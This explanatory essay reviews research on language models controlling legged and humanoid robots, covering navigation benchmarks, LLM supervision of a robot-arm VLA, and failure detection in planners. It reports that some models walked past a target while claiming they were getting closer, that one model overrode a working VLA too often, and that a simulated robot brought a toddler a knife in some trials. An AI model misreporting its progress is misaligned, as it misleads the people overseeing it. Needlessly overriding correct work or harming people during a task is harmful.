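Today's models are too slow to control a legged robot directly. That would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models managed only about 0.2 to 0.4, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without extended reasoning. In the worked pendulum example, an error of 1 mm in the capture point would grow to more than 10 m in 2.5 seconds, so the robot would fall long before the next command. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while each model computed its answer. Even so, no model got a simulated Unitree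 G1 humanoid to its feet from a collapsed position. Having the models write control programs worked better, at least for a four-legged robot. Programs by the three best Claude models balanced a simulated Go2 for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted.

When a trained walking policy controlled the legs, the models could focus on navigation. They sent velocity commands and received images from a forward-facing camera. Claude Mythos Preview had the best average score, 54.1 out of 100, over eleven tasks that included mazes, searches and returning home from memory. Claude Opus 4.6's best average was 40.4.

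One task tests replanning directly by placing invisible walls between the robot and a goal it can see. The model has to infer that there is a wall when the robot fails to advance, then try another route. Opus 4.6 scored 15% and the newer Opus 4.7 only 3%, although Opus 4.7 was much better at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn. The drop may be partly noise, since the study lists 100 trials for each model and condition across the eleven tasks. If 100 is the total, each task had only about nine trials.

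In another task, the robot patrols four points while the software secretly distorts its commands by a growing amount. The model has to detect that the robot isn't moving as commanded and compensate. LocoFormer makes this kind of comparison continuously for its joints, while a language model has to make it from occasional camera pictures and its record of past commands. A camera view from behind and above the robot helped the models on this task and the one with invisible walls, apparently because it made the robot's position easier to follow.

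A compass reading was the most useful navigation aid, improving the score of every model and setting that the researchers tried. Berman and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is keeping track of where the robot is. Runs with a real Go2 support this. When told to walk up to a table marked with a blue X, some older models went past it while reporting that they were getting closer. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, saw the table reflected in a glass door and charged at the door. In these runs, the models still had the right goal but lacked an accurate idea of the scene, and persisting without one can make things worse.

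### What supervision costs and gains

Berman and colleagues also let the language models supervise MolmoAct, a VLA for robot arms. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Without MolmoAct, the best language model completed 5.5% of the 40 simulated kitchen tasks. Every language model did far better with MolmoAct, but always worse than MolmoAct did on its own.

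Much of the loss came from models interfering when they didn't need to. Mythos Preview, the strongest model on most tests, did worse here than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode MolmoAct too often. Good supervision depends on recognising when the arm is already doing the right thing, and a model can be good at planning but bad at this.

The result was different on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete at all. Several language models had some success by correcting it, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. With 36 trials per model, the exact ranking is uncertain. Supervision therefore seems to reduce performance on familiar tasks and improve it on unfamiliar ones. A sensible system would intervene only when the VLA gets stuck, which requires a way to detect this.

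### Results with newer models

Language models have improved quickly since then. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test from November in which nine models controlled a simulated G1 on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted it in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5.

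All nine models succeeded in every navigation episode, walking the robot to its goal without moving any of the packages in the room. They might still fail the tests by Berman and colleagues, because the packages were visible and the practice runs gave the models a chance to prepare. Laurente-Ticong notes that a separate controller kept the robot balanced, so the episodes tested whether the models could find a way through a room, not whether they could keep the robot upright.

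Handling objects was much harder. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model ended with any laundry in the washing machine. Whenever the robot succeeded in moving a box to a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers, a modest example of finding another way to reach a goal. In an extra test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, despite being told it was fragile.

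In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found a related gap between describing the right action and carrying it out. Five recent Claude models nearly always behaved well in written scenarios, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The failures are also not clear evidence of goal misgeneralisation, because a robot with the right goal can still do harm if it misunderstands its surroundings.

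### Detecting a failed step

Commercial developers usually divide the work among more than one model. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a request, such as cleaning up a spill, into steps like finding a rag and going to the spill. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a later version of this design, in which a planning model also checks whether each step has succeeded before moving on to the next.

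In the current version, from July 2026, a planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2 observes the room, works out the steps, passes them to a separate VLA that moves the robot, and tracks progress until the task is done (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Tasks can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the planner can detect spills, slips and misalignments from video and retry a failed step without restarting the whole task.

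It judges progress in two ways, which Google's *Video understanding* describes. Progress classification puts a video into one of five brackets, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. Moment finding identifies when something happens, such as a cup becoming full. Hansen and Xu report 57.4% accuracy on progress classification and 91.3% on moment finding, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds.

Guessing among five equally common brackets would be right 20% of the time, so 57.4% is well above chance but still wrong in more than two cases out of five. Many of the errors may be only one bracket off. An average error of 0.96 seconds is small enough for deciding when to start the next step but too large for catching a slip, because the sliding cup from the earlier example would travel 19 cm in that time. Fast corrections have to come from the VLA or the joint controllers.

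A simple model shows why detecting failures matters so much. Suppose a task has ten steps, the robot completes each with probability p, and the planner notices a failed step with probability d and then allows one retry. The chance of finishing the task is

[p + (1 − p) × d × p]¹⁰

With p = 0.9 and no failure detection, the robot finishes 35% of the time. This rises to 57% if the planner detects half of the failures and to 83% if it detects 90% of them, with no improvement in the arm itself. The model assumes that the robot can always retry, which is not true after it breaks a glass, for example. It also assumes that the planner never interrupts a step that is going well, but the MolmoAct results suggest that such interruptions are a real risk.

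Retrying the same step is also the easiest form of persistence. To try another approach, the planner has to recognise that a step will keep failing and replace it. Sometimes it should give up. Parada describes a new safety test, ASIMOV-Agentic, that measures whether the planner can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. A robot that passed would be less persistent than the system Soares describes but more useful in most homes.

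### One ability or two

Skild AI's claims for LocoFormer suggest that joint-level adaptation will extend to goals. There is a reasonable argument for this, since LocoFormer's training rewards a network for using its early mistakes to do better later, and that principle isn't specific to legs. A network that practised in buildings where doors jam and corridors close might learn to look for another route in the same way. Some researchers also expect the layers to merge. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* quotes Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, who thinks one large model could be very good at both reasoning and movement.

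GPT-6 Astra is some evidence for that, since it can specify exact gripper positions itself instead of leaving them to a robotics model. But it pauses for seconds between movements. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot.

The alternative view is that motor skill and goal pursuit are separate abilities that engineers join together, and current systems fit this view better. LocoFormer has no destination, while the language models need another controller to keep the robot standing. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same split when it worked with a robot dog in Ilie, Freeman and Troy's *Project Fetch* (2026). It was about 20 times faster than the quickest human team at the tasks people had completed in an earlier experiment, but still had trouble moving a ball precisely.

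However, a split between today's systems may only reflect their training. Nobody has reported training a LocoFormer-style network on blocked routes and finding that it failed. The layers also don't join as neatly as the word "engineering" suggests. The language models made MolmoAct worse at familiar tasks, and grasping is hard partly because the right plan depends on how the fingers touch the object. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that roboticists at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026 still disagreed about how to build general-purpose robots.

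An experiment could distinguish between the two views. Researchers would train two copies of the same network to reach destinations in simulated buildings, with the same amount of practice. One copy would always have the same healthy body, while the other would get a different or damaged body in each episode. Researchers would then give both copies healthy bodies and test them on a kind of obstacle neither had met, such as a door that opens only with a button. If the copy trained in varied bodies did better, motor adaptation would have carried over to pursuing a goal. If that training helped it only to move in altered bodies, engineers would have to keep supplying the goals separately.
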